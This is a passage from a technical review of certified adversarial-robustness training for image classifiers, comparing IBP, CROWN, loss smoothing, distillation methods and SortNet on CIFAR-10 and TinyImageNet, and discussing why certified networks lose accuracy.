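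The hBox result is the most informative. This method treats stable neurons exactly and unstable ones as IBP does, so it is provably never looser than IBP. Any weights that IBP can certify on a set of images, hBox can certify on at least as many of them. Its best possible result is therefore at least as good as IBP's, yet training on it gave 17 points less on the fully connected network. Certifiable capacity went up and effective capacity went down, which points to the optimizer. (The figures are for test images, so some of the difference could also come from generalization.)

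### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. An example is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only trainable parameter. The ReLU's input, z = x + w, ranges over [w − 1, w + 1]. For w ≤ 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by the line 0, so its lower bound on the output is 1. For w slightly above 0, it switches to the line z, whose minimum is w − 1, and the bound becomes w. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides and IBP computes it exactly.

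If training minimizes this quantity starting from w = 0.5, the gradient leads down towards zero. One step too far puts w on the flat part, where the value is 1 and the gradient is zero, so training stops. hBox has a different kind of jump, which occurs when a neuron becomes stably on and the method switches from an interval to an exact formula for it.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Under IBP, shifting the first layer's weights along a line changes the output bounds in a piecewise-linear way. Under DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights, and later layers multiply and add many such ratios, so the bound becomes a ratio of two polynomials. In the worst case, their degree can reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many poor local optima.

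IBP is the only method in the table without either problem, which fits the explanation, but a comparison of five methods cannot rule out some other advantage of IBP. A separate experiment tests discontinuity more directly by deliberately loosening IBP, widening each interval before every ReLU. One version always added 2 on each side and certified 73.4% of MNIST images. Other versions added an amount between 0 and 2 that jumped as the bounds changed, which made them tighter but discontinuous. With one jump per unit, the certified share rose to 78.3%, so the extra tightness outweighed the harm from discontinuity. With 100 jumps the share fell to 68.0%, and with 1,000 it fell to 11.3%, about what a network gets by always guessing the same digit. No comparable experiment isolates the effect of sensitivity.

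The researchers also modified the relaxations to remove jumps or sensitivity, but repairing one property often harmed another, and no variant beat IBP. In 2021, Sungyoon Lee and colleagues had proposed a theoretical explanation for the paradox, also based on the smoothness of the loss. Jovanović's group objects that this explanation assumes Lipschitz continuity (a limit on how fast the loss can change), which hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP violate.

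### Smoothing the loss

If the bounds are good and the loss surface is bad, one can try to repair the surface. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), with each entry of e drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

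They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, provided the original does not grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local minima shallower. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.5, the smoothed bound is 0.88 at w = −0.5, about 0.70 at w = 0, and lowest at w ≈ 0.26, so the flat part now slopes towards the minimum. On a small convolutional network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the whole surface.

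The average cannot be computed exactly, so two methods estimate its gradient. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite points θ + e and θ − e and weights each direction e by the difference in loss. It doesn't use gradients of the bound, so it works even with non-differentiable bounds. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at two perturbed points, which only doubles the computation needed for training.

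RGS averages slopes, so it doesn't repair jumps. In the one-neuron example the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so the average is never negative, and it pushes w across the jump wherever w starts. The smoothed loss also has a downward slope from the jump, which RGS misses. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but RGS often works as well as PGPE or better. On a network with about 7,000 parameters, trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN certified 36.72% with ordinary gradients, 38.95% with PGPE and 41.14% with RGS. Balauca and colleagues attribute PGPE's lower figure to its gradient estimate, which covers only 128 directions. Still, RGS's success suggests that the gain doesn't come only from removing jumps.

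Under PGPE, the order of the methods reversed. Certified accuracy was 34.09% with IBP, 37.51% with CROWN-IBP and 38.95% with CROWN, all starting from the same kind of PGD-trained network. This is direct evidence that tight bounds can give better networks when the optimizer can use them effectively.

PGPE is too expensive for more than tiny networks. Training one with 5,200 parameters for MNIST took 304 GPU-hours with 256 loss evaluations per step and 1,192 with 1,024 evaluations. The larger run raised certified accuracy from 94.19% to 94.50%, and the starting network already had 94.02%. RGS is up to 40 times faster, so Balauca and colleagues could apply it to larger networks. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all certified with branch and bound:

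| Network | Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 0.28 million parameters | IBP | 54.92 | 45.36 |
| | MTL-IBP | 67.03 | 53.81 |
| | CROWN | 65.43 | 53.16 |
| | CROWN with RGS | 67.88 | 54.91 |
| 5 layers, 1.25 million parameters | MTL-IBP | 70.60 | 56.36 |
| | CROWN with RGS | 72.64 | 59.34 |

On the smaller network, most of the gain over IBP comes without smoothing. Plain CROWN training is 10.5 points ahead in standard accuracy and 7.8 in certified accuracy, and RGS adds 2.5 and 1.8 points. The paradox therefore does not hold for every network. It did hold on a three-layer network at the same radius with the same verifier, where IBP certified one point more than CROWN, so the size or depth of the network seems to matter. IBP's errors compound with depth, so a tighter bound can help more in deeper networks.

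The 1.25-million-parameter network trained with CROWN and RGS also beats the IBP-trained CNN7 of CTBench, which has 17.2 million parameters, by 5 points of standard and 3 points of certified accuracy. It remains well behind CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP. Whether tight bounds would beat MTL-IBP on CNN7 is unknown, because training CNN7 with CROWN bounds takes too much computation.

At a radius of 8/255 the advantage disappears. On the smaller five-layer network, CROWN with RGS reached 25.25% certified accuracy, against 29.12% for IBP and 29.62% for MTL-IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised this to 29.25%, with standard accuracy 0.6 points higher than IBP's. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius leaves so many neurons unstable that only strong regularization makes the network provable, and a tight bound regularizes less.

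### Pulling features towards a robust teacher

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce something a teacher network computes. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses an adversarially trained teacher with the same CNN7 architecture as the student. It compares the two networks' features, the activations that feed the last linear layer.

For each feature, CC-Dist takes the student's value at the attack point and its IBP interval, and shrinks the interval towards the value by the factor α. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the clean image to the farther end of the shrunken interval. For example, if the student's feature is 1 at the attack point, with an IBP interval of [0, 3], and the teacher's is 1.2, then α = 0.01 gives a shrunken interval of [0.99, 1.02] and a penalty of 0.04, nearly all of it because the student's value is too low. With α = 0.5, the interval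 is [0.5, 2] and the penalty is 0.64, which training can reduce mainly by narrowing the interval. CC-Dist adds the sum of these penalties, with a fixed weight, to the CC-IBP loss at the same α.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over six runs, CC-Dist reached 81.59% standard and 64.43% certified accuracy, compared with 79.83% and 63.51% for CC-IBP. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, but the certified accuracies, 35.05% and 34.89%, are indistinguishable. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, standard accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. Similar penalties improved SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R at small radii, but SABR and MTL-IBP did not clearly benefit at 8/255.

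The next table compares students from single runs with their teachers. Certified accuracy is measured on only the first 500 test images, so it can exceed the accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| | Student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
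| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| | Student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| | Student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |

At 2/255, the teacher is 8.4 points more accurate on clean images than CC-IBP, and distillation recovers 1.8 of those points. At 8/255, the gap is 24 points and distillation recovers one.

On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher with a PreActResNet18 that was 3.7 points more accurate, but the student lost about one point in both standard and certified accuracy. The teacher's robustness does matter. At 2/255, a teacher trained without attacks gave the student the same standard accuracy, 81.48%, but only 62.52% certified accuracy, less than CC-IBP achieves with no teacher. Distillation adds little training time on CIFAR-10, but De Palma estimates that it makes verification at 2/255 about 55% slower.

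### Matching the teacher's output

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, has a simpler loss:

(1 − α) × KL(teacher's probabilities on the clean image, student's probabilities at the attack point) + α × (IBP loss)

The KL divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The formula is the same as MTL-IBP's, except that the teacher's probabilities replace the correct label. The usual adversarial loss keeps falling however large the true class's lead grows, whereas the KL term is smallest at a finite lead. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the KL term is smallest when cat's logit exceeds dog's by ln 8 ≈ 2.1.

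The table gives standard and certified accuracy in percent. It includes SortNet, which is not a ReLU network.

| Dataset and radius | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 67.72 / 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

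AD-CERT certifies 0.3 to 0.5 points more images than CC-Dist in every row, but its standard accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. Melis and colleagues report a much larger advantage, 5.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, when they train both methods in the same code base with the same teacher. That figure depends on a weak rerun of CC-Dist, which certified 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's own average. Melis and colleagues name the choice of teacher as the main remaining difference from the original setup. Over three seeds at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.05%, but the MTL-IBP runs varied by 0.9 points, so the lead is uncertain.

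The researchers also removed the IBP term and trained students on the teacher's probabilities alone. At 2/255, the student reached 88.64% standard accuracy, against the teacher's 88.67%, and withstood AutoAttack on slightly more images. Restoring the IBP term with α = 0.01 lowered the student's standard accuracy to 79.21%. At 8/255, restoring it with α = 0.5 lowered standard accuracy from 77.08% to 53.49%. Distillation can therefore transfer nearly all of the teacher's accuracy to a network of the same architecture, but the student's accuracy drops when training also has to tighten the bounds.

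### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

SortNet avoids the bounding problem because its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. If every pixel moves by at most ε, the true class's lead shrinks by at most 2ε, so a lead above 2ε on the clean image proves that the prediction cannot change. At 8/255, SortNet certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 test images, about 4.5 points more than the best ReLU network in the table, with similar standard accuracy. At the smaller radii, it is far behind on both measures. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255. SortNet's result shows that higher certified accuracy is possible at that radius, but its standard accuracy of 54.84% is more than 20 points below that of adversarially trained CNN7 networks.

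## Does lost capacity explain the accuracy gap?

According to the capacity argument, certified training makes networks less accurate by limiting the functions they can learn. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the architecture unchanged, replacing the full interval bound with a partial loss recovers about half of the gap in standard accuracy between IBP and PGD training. The bound therefore causes much of the gap at that radius. At 8/255, the same change recovers only about a fifth of the gap, and the cause of the rest is much less clear.

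The argument has four premises:

1. Losses computed from interval bounds reward properties that tighten the bounds, such as inactive neurons, small weights and paths that do not cancel.
2. Networks trained on these losses acquire the properties.
3. Networks with these properties can fit fewer functions.
4. This restriction, more than any other cause, makes certified networks less accurate than adversarially trained ones.

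Each premise could hold while the next one fails. For example, a network could have many inactive neurons and still fit everything its task requires. An experiment that changes only the radius or the bound's share of the loss can show a cause, but a comparison of methods that differ in several ways shows only a correlation.

### How training on bounds changes a network

A simple calculation shows that the incentive exists for biases and weights, but Mao and colleagues' proof for propagation tightness covers only idealized linear networks.

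Experiments show that networks respond to the incentive. Mao and colleagues found that increasing the training radius raised τ under IBP but had little effect on it under PGD. A faster increase in ε also produced more inactive neurons. The evidence on weight size is weaker because the shrinkage was measured in networks trained with linear relaxations.

Bounds can also tighten without any incentive to switch neurons off. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, add a penalty called ForwAbs to adversarial training. It equals the sum of the entries of

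2ε |W_L| ··· |W₂| |W₁| **1**,

which is the total width of the IBP output intervals if every neuron stays on. The formula contains no biases. In the worked example the penalty is 4, the width of [−2, 2]. Lowering the hidden biases by 1 and then by 3 cuts the IBP width to 2 and then to 0, but the penalty stays at 4.

On an 18-layer residual network at 8/255, ForwAbs reduced the IBP loss to roughly the level MTL-IBP reached, but a strong ℓ1 penalty did not. Constraining the weights along whole paths can therefore produce much of the tightening, and much more than shrinking all weights at the same rate does.

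### Do these properties limit what a network can fit?

Dead neurons reduce a network to a smaller one, but that network may still be large enough for the task. Shi and colleagues wrote that too many inactive neurons harm a model's capacity, but they relied on earlier work about standard training. Two networks can compute the same linear function with a tightness τ of 1 in one and 1/3 in the other, so a high τ need not limit the function.

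Comparing results on training images and new ones is a more direct test. If a network had too little capacity and no other problem, it would do about equally badly on both, and restricting it further would not help. But in CTBench, Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly. They raised the weight of an ℓ1 penalty until training and validation results roughly matched. The table shows the penalty's effect on IBP training.

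| Dataset and radius | ℓ1 weight | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0 | 67.81 | 55.45 |
| | 10⁻⁶ | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.41 | 54.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| | 10⁻⁶ | 48.31 | 34.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0 | 25.68 | 19.04 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 26.77 | 19.82 |

On TinyImageNet, adding an ℓ1 penalty improved both standard and certified accuracy, which we would not expect if lost capacity alone explained the gap. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the gain in certified accuracy was half a percentage point, less than the standard deviation between random seeds. At 8/255, even the smallest penalty did harm, and all six certified methods did best without one.

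In all five combinations of dataset and radius, the best ℓ1 weight was larger for PGD adversarial training than for IBP, by a factor of 5 to 20 wherever the IBP weight was nonzero. This suggests that the IBP loss already regularizes the network, and that at 8/255 it provides enough regularization or too much.

Overfitting and lost capacity can occur together. A network may be too constrained to separate all the perturbation boxes in its training set and still fit patterns that don't carry over to new images. The overfitting in CTBench therefore shows that lost capacity isn't the only problem, but it may still be one of several.

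### Tightness and certified accuracy across methods

CTBench also compares the tightness of six certified training methods with their certified accuracy. At small radii the relation is perfectly negative, since every method with looser bounds certifies more images. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of test images that IBP alone can certify gives a rough indication of tightness:

| Method | Certified by IBP alone (%) | Certified by branch and bound (%) | Standard accuracy (%) |
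|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 55.99 | 67.49 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 57.11 | 67.60 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 61.27 | 74.44 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 63.61 | 77.86 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 64.21 | 77.05 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 64.41 | 78.82 |

The first two columns of figures run in exactly opposite orders. Standard accuracy follows the same pattern with one exception.

At large radii, the relation between tightness and certified accuracy is unclear. Networks with similar tightness can have quite different certified accuracies, and the loosest network is not always the best. Mao and colleagues conclude that reducing regularization helps most at small radii and can hurt at large ones if done badly. Melis and colleagues likewise describe the best current methods as moving away from over-regularized training.

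These comparisons are correlational because the six methods differ in their losses and settings. Mao and colleagues also chose each method's settings for high certified accuracy under a strong verifier, which favours loose networks at small radii because the verifier can handle them there. The causal evidence comes from varying only SABR's λ at 2/255. Using less of the bound helped, but the experiment could not isolate the effect of tightness.

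### How much of the gap comes from the bound

The table shows CTBench results for CIFAR-10, where CNN7's standard accuracy falls in three steps as training moves from ordinary images to the full interval bound.

| Change in training | Points lost at 2/255 | Points lost at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training to PGD | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| PGD to MTL-IBP | 9.9 | 24.4 |
| MTL-IBP to IBP | 11.3 | 5.8 |

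The last step changes little besides the loss, so the resulting drop in accuracy is caused by relying on the bound alone. The step is large at 2/255 because MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a weight of only 0.01. At 8/255 the weight is already 0.5, which means the bound has much of its effect on training before the last step.

The middle step at 8/255 is therefore the hardest to interpret. Its 24-point drop could come from the strong IBP term. When Melis and colleagues added this term to distillation at the same weight of 0.5, standard accuracy also fell by more than 23 points. However, COLT and IBP-R, which use little or none of the interval bound, also ended about 18 points below PGD training on the four-layer network at 8/255. Making a network provable at this radius seems to reduce accuracy substantially even when the bounds remain loose.

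### Hard optimization

Training might fail to find accurate certifiable networks even though the loss would favour them. The paradox of certified training, in which tighter bounds often gave worse networks, shows that optimizers can fail in this way. The decline in training-set fit beyond seven layers is also consistent with this explanation.

For plain IBP on CNN7 at 2/255, though, the objective looks like the larger problem. The MTL-IBP network has better standard and certified accuracy, but IBP can certify it on only 0.62% of test images. Its IBP loss is therefore probably far higher than that of the IBP-trained network. If so, minimizing the IBP loss more successfully would not favor the better network. Mao and colleagues also cite a finding that IBP training converges to a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough, but CNN7 may be far too narrow for that result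 to apply.

This does not rule out a third network with both a low IBP loss and high accuracy. Baader and colleagues proved that such networks exist at some size, but nobody has shown whether CNN7 is large enough to represent one. If it is, hard optimization would explain the rest of the gap. The distinction between hard optimization and lost capacity is partly verbal, because effective capacity means what training reaches, and a poor optimizer reduces it just as a restrictive loss does. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, since hard optimization calls for a better optimizer and a restrictive loss calls for a different loss.

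### Tuning

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* shows that part of the published accuracy gap came from poorly chosen hyperparameters. The researchers searched all hyperparameters jointly, with three runs of 100 trials per method and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of standard accuracy over its best earlier result, and SABR gained more than a point in both standard and certified accuracy.

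Earlier work often chose settings for a single goal. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues aimed for certified accuracy and treated standard accuracy as secondary. Part of the gap in their table therefore comes from choosing one point on the trade-off between the two.

The tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP networks differed from earlier ones mainly in how much they trained on the ordinary loss for clean images. Later studies had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the bound, and the search brought it back, often with longer warmup. Mao and colleagues found that some earlier code changed the batch-normalization statistics in the middle of a training step, which prevented mixing the clean loss with the robust loss. After they fixed this, giving the clean loss some weight improved both accuracies at small radii. These gains fit the tuning explanation, but they also fit the capacity argument, since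 training more on the clean loss reduces the pressure from the bound.

Tuning does not close the gap. The best tuned SABR network at 2/255 reaches 81.96% standard accuracy, almost 7 points below PGD training. The paper concludes that progress has stalled at 8/255, where older methods are still among the best.

Some of the reported progress is also inflated, because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images. When the paper's search used a held-out fifth of the training set instead, every method's results on CIFAR-10 were worse. Adversarial baselines have fewer settings to tune, so they probably benefit less from tuning on the test images, and the true gap may be slightly wider than the published one.

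### The cost of robustness itself

Robustness can reduce accuracy with any training method. Suppose two classes are equally common, one spread evenly over [0, 1] and the other over [1, 2], with ε = 0.1. A boundary at 1 classifies every clean point correctly, but points within 0.1 of it are not robust. Moving the boundary doesn't help, so no classifier can be robustly correct on more than 90% of the points.

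*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives limits on certified accuracy from the error that even the best possible classifier makes. In one experiment the limit was 85.72%, and a small network reached 84.24% with certified training. Its standard accuracy fell only slightly, to 89.66%. For that problem, a better training method could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

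This explanation accounts poorly for the gap between certified and adversarial training. With the same data and radius, PGD-trained networks lose 2.6 points of standard accuracy relative to standard training at 2/255 and 12.6 at 8/255. Certified networks lose more standard accuracy without becoming more robust. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network has about the same empirical robust accuracy as the PGD network. SortNet certifies 40.39% of the test images at this radius, so the data cannot be what limits ReLU networks to about 35%.

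Some images seem to be difficult for every certified method. In CTBench, all six methods failed to certify the same 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, although only 766 would be expected if the methods failed independently. All six certified another 2,268 images, compared with an expected 18. Mao and colleagues suggest that each input may have an intrinsic difficulty. However, the six networks share an architecture and rely on interval bounds, so the overlap could also reflect a shared limitation. Comparing the failures with those of an adversarially trained network under attack would help distinguish these explanations.

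### Random seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. All reached at least 99.4% test accuracy. At ε = 0.007, a verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. They also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness that reported no confidence intervals, and found that the largest improvement was 9.85 points.

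Le and Cao trained these networks with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which does nothing to make them provable, rather than with certified training. They also chose radii at which certification succeeds on some images and fails on others, so small differences between networks can have large effects on the results. In CTBench, the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.72 points for any certified method on any dataset.

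Seed variance therefore cannot explain gaps of 21 or 30 points, but it matters for differences of less than a point, such as the effect of the ℓ1 penalty at 2/255 or the ranking of methods by certified accuracy at 8/255.

### A better network from the same architecture

Distillation is a useful test because the architecture stays the same. At 2/255, De Palma's CC-Dist students had higher standard and certified accuracy than CC-IBP networks. CNN7 could therefore represent a better certifiable network than the one CC-IBP training had found, so the architecture's limits don't explain the whole shortfall. The same happened on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, where CC-Dist raised standard accuracy from 26.41% to 28.62% and certified accuracy from 13.56% to 14.12%.

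The teacher was still far ahead there, with 40.30% standard accuracy. De Palma also varied the weight of the distillation term on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, standard and empirical accuracy rose steadily with the weight, but certified accuracy peaked and then fell. A student that follows its teacher closely enough becomes accurate in the same way, but also as hard to verify as the teacher.

The test supports a claim about effective capacity, since training with a different signal found a network that the original loss had not. It doesn't show why the signal helped. The teacher's features might have made optimization easier or improved generalization to new images. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by only about one point, so the test gives little evidence about whether provable ReLU networks can close the remaining 23-point gap.

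### Certified training for empirical robustness

If pressure from the bound always reduced useful capacity, certified training should also do worse when the only goal is to withstand attacks. De Palma and colleagues tested this by tuning certified losses for accuracy under attack. They mostly combined these losses with single-step attacks, which take little compute. Training on single-step attacks alone can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network still resists those attacks but suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones.

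The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for CNN7, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with 5 and 10 attack steps, and N-FGSM is a single-step attack with added noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 16/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 24/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, 24/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
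| PGD-5 | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD-10 | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |

Exp-IBP outperformed PGD-5 at all three CIFAR-10 radii. At 8/255, its loss gave the IBP bound so little weight that IBP could not certify any of the test images. A small amount of IBP therefore does not prevent competitive robustness.

Pure IBP is almost 11 points behind PGD-10 at 8/255, matches it at 16/255 and is ahead at 24/255. A severe restriction can apparently help when the perturbations are so large that even the best networks withstand attacks on fewer than a fifth of the images. On CIFAR-100 the restriction hurts. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, and a shortage of capacity would have the same effect.

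The results also depended on the architecture. Certified losses also prevented catastrophic overfitting on the 18-layer residual network, but they compared less well with multi-step training there than on CNN7. Before training, the residual network's IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower networks.

These results concern robustness, and clean accuracy still falls short. Tuning for accuracy under AutoAttack lowered clean accuracy considerably. With a milder setting at 20/255, the residual network avoided catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 without a significant loss of clean accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on how strongly training enforces the bound.

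### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several experiments could show which property, if any, is responsible for the lost accuracy.

Researchers could test whether dead neurons limit accuracy by reviving them in a trained IBP network. They would find the neurons that output zero on every training image, give them new incoming weights, set their outgoing weights to zero, and continue training. The zero outgoing weights leave the function and its bounds unchanged at the start. If accuracy then rose more than in a control network given the same extra training, dead neurons had been limiting the network. If the neurons died again, the training loss would be the obstacle. The remedies of Shi and colleagues and the leaky ReLU keep more neurons trainable and improve accuracy, but they act throughout training and also change other things.

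The opposite experiment would be to delete the dead neurons and train the smaller network from scratch with PGD. If the smaller network still came close to 88.67% standard accuracy at 2/255, the number of usable neurons could not explain why IBP reaches only 67.49%.

Adding a penalty on local tightness to PGD training could test whether tight bounds alone reduce accuracy. The penalty could push the network to a chosen tightness τ, such as the 0.80 that IBP produces on the four-layer network at 2/255. That network reaches 81.2% standard accuracy with PGD training and no penalty, and 63.0% with IBP. If the penalty lowered accuracy to about 63%, the demand for tight bounds would be enough to cause the drop. If accuracy stayed near 81%, tightness would be a side effect of something else in IBP training. Repeating the experiment with several losses at the same τ would separate the effect of tightness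 from that of the loss function.

The IBP loss rewards inactive neurons, but ForwAbs does not. One test would be to train two networks to the same IBP loss, one with each method, and compare their accuracy and number of dead neurons. This would show whether switching neurons off lowers accuracy further than the weight constraints already do.

**Fitting random labels.** Studies of memorization measure effective capacity by giving training images random labels and counting how many a network can learn. Running this test on CNN7 with PGD, MTL-IBP and IBP at the same radius would compare the losses directly. Random labels carry no pattern that could generalize, so differences in overfitting would not affect the result. At 2/255 the perturbation boxes of almost all CIFAR-10 images do not overlap, so a network could in principle fit their labels robustly. If IBP fitted far fewer labels than PGD,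 this would show that it reduces effective capacity, and repeating the test at several widths would show how much of the reduction extra neurons can offset.
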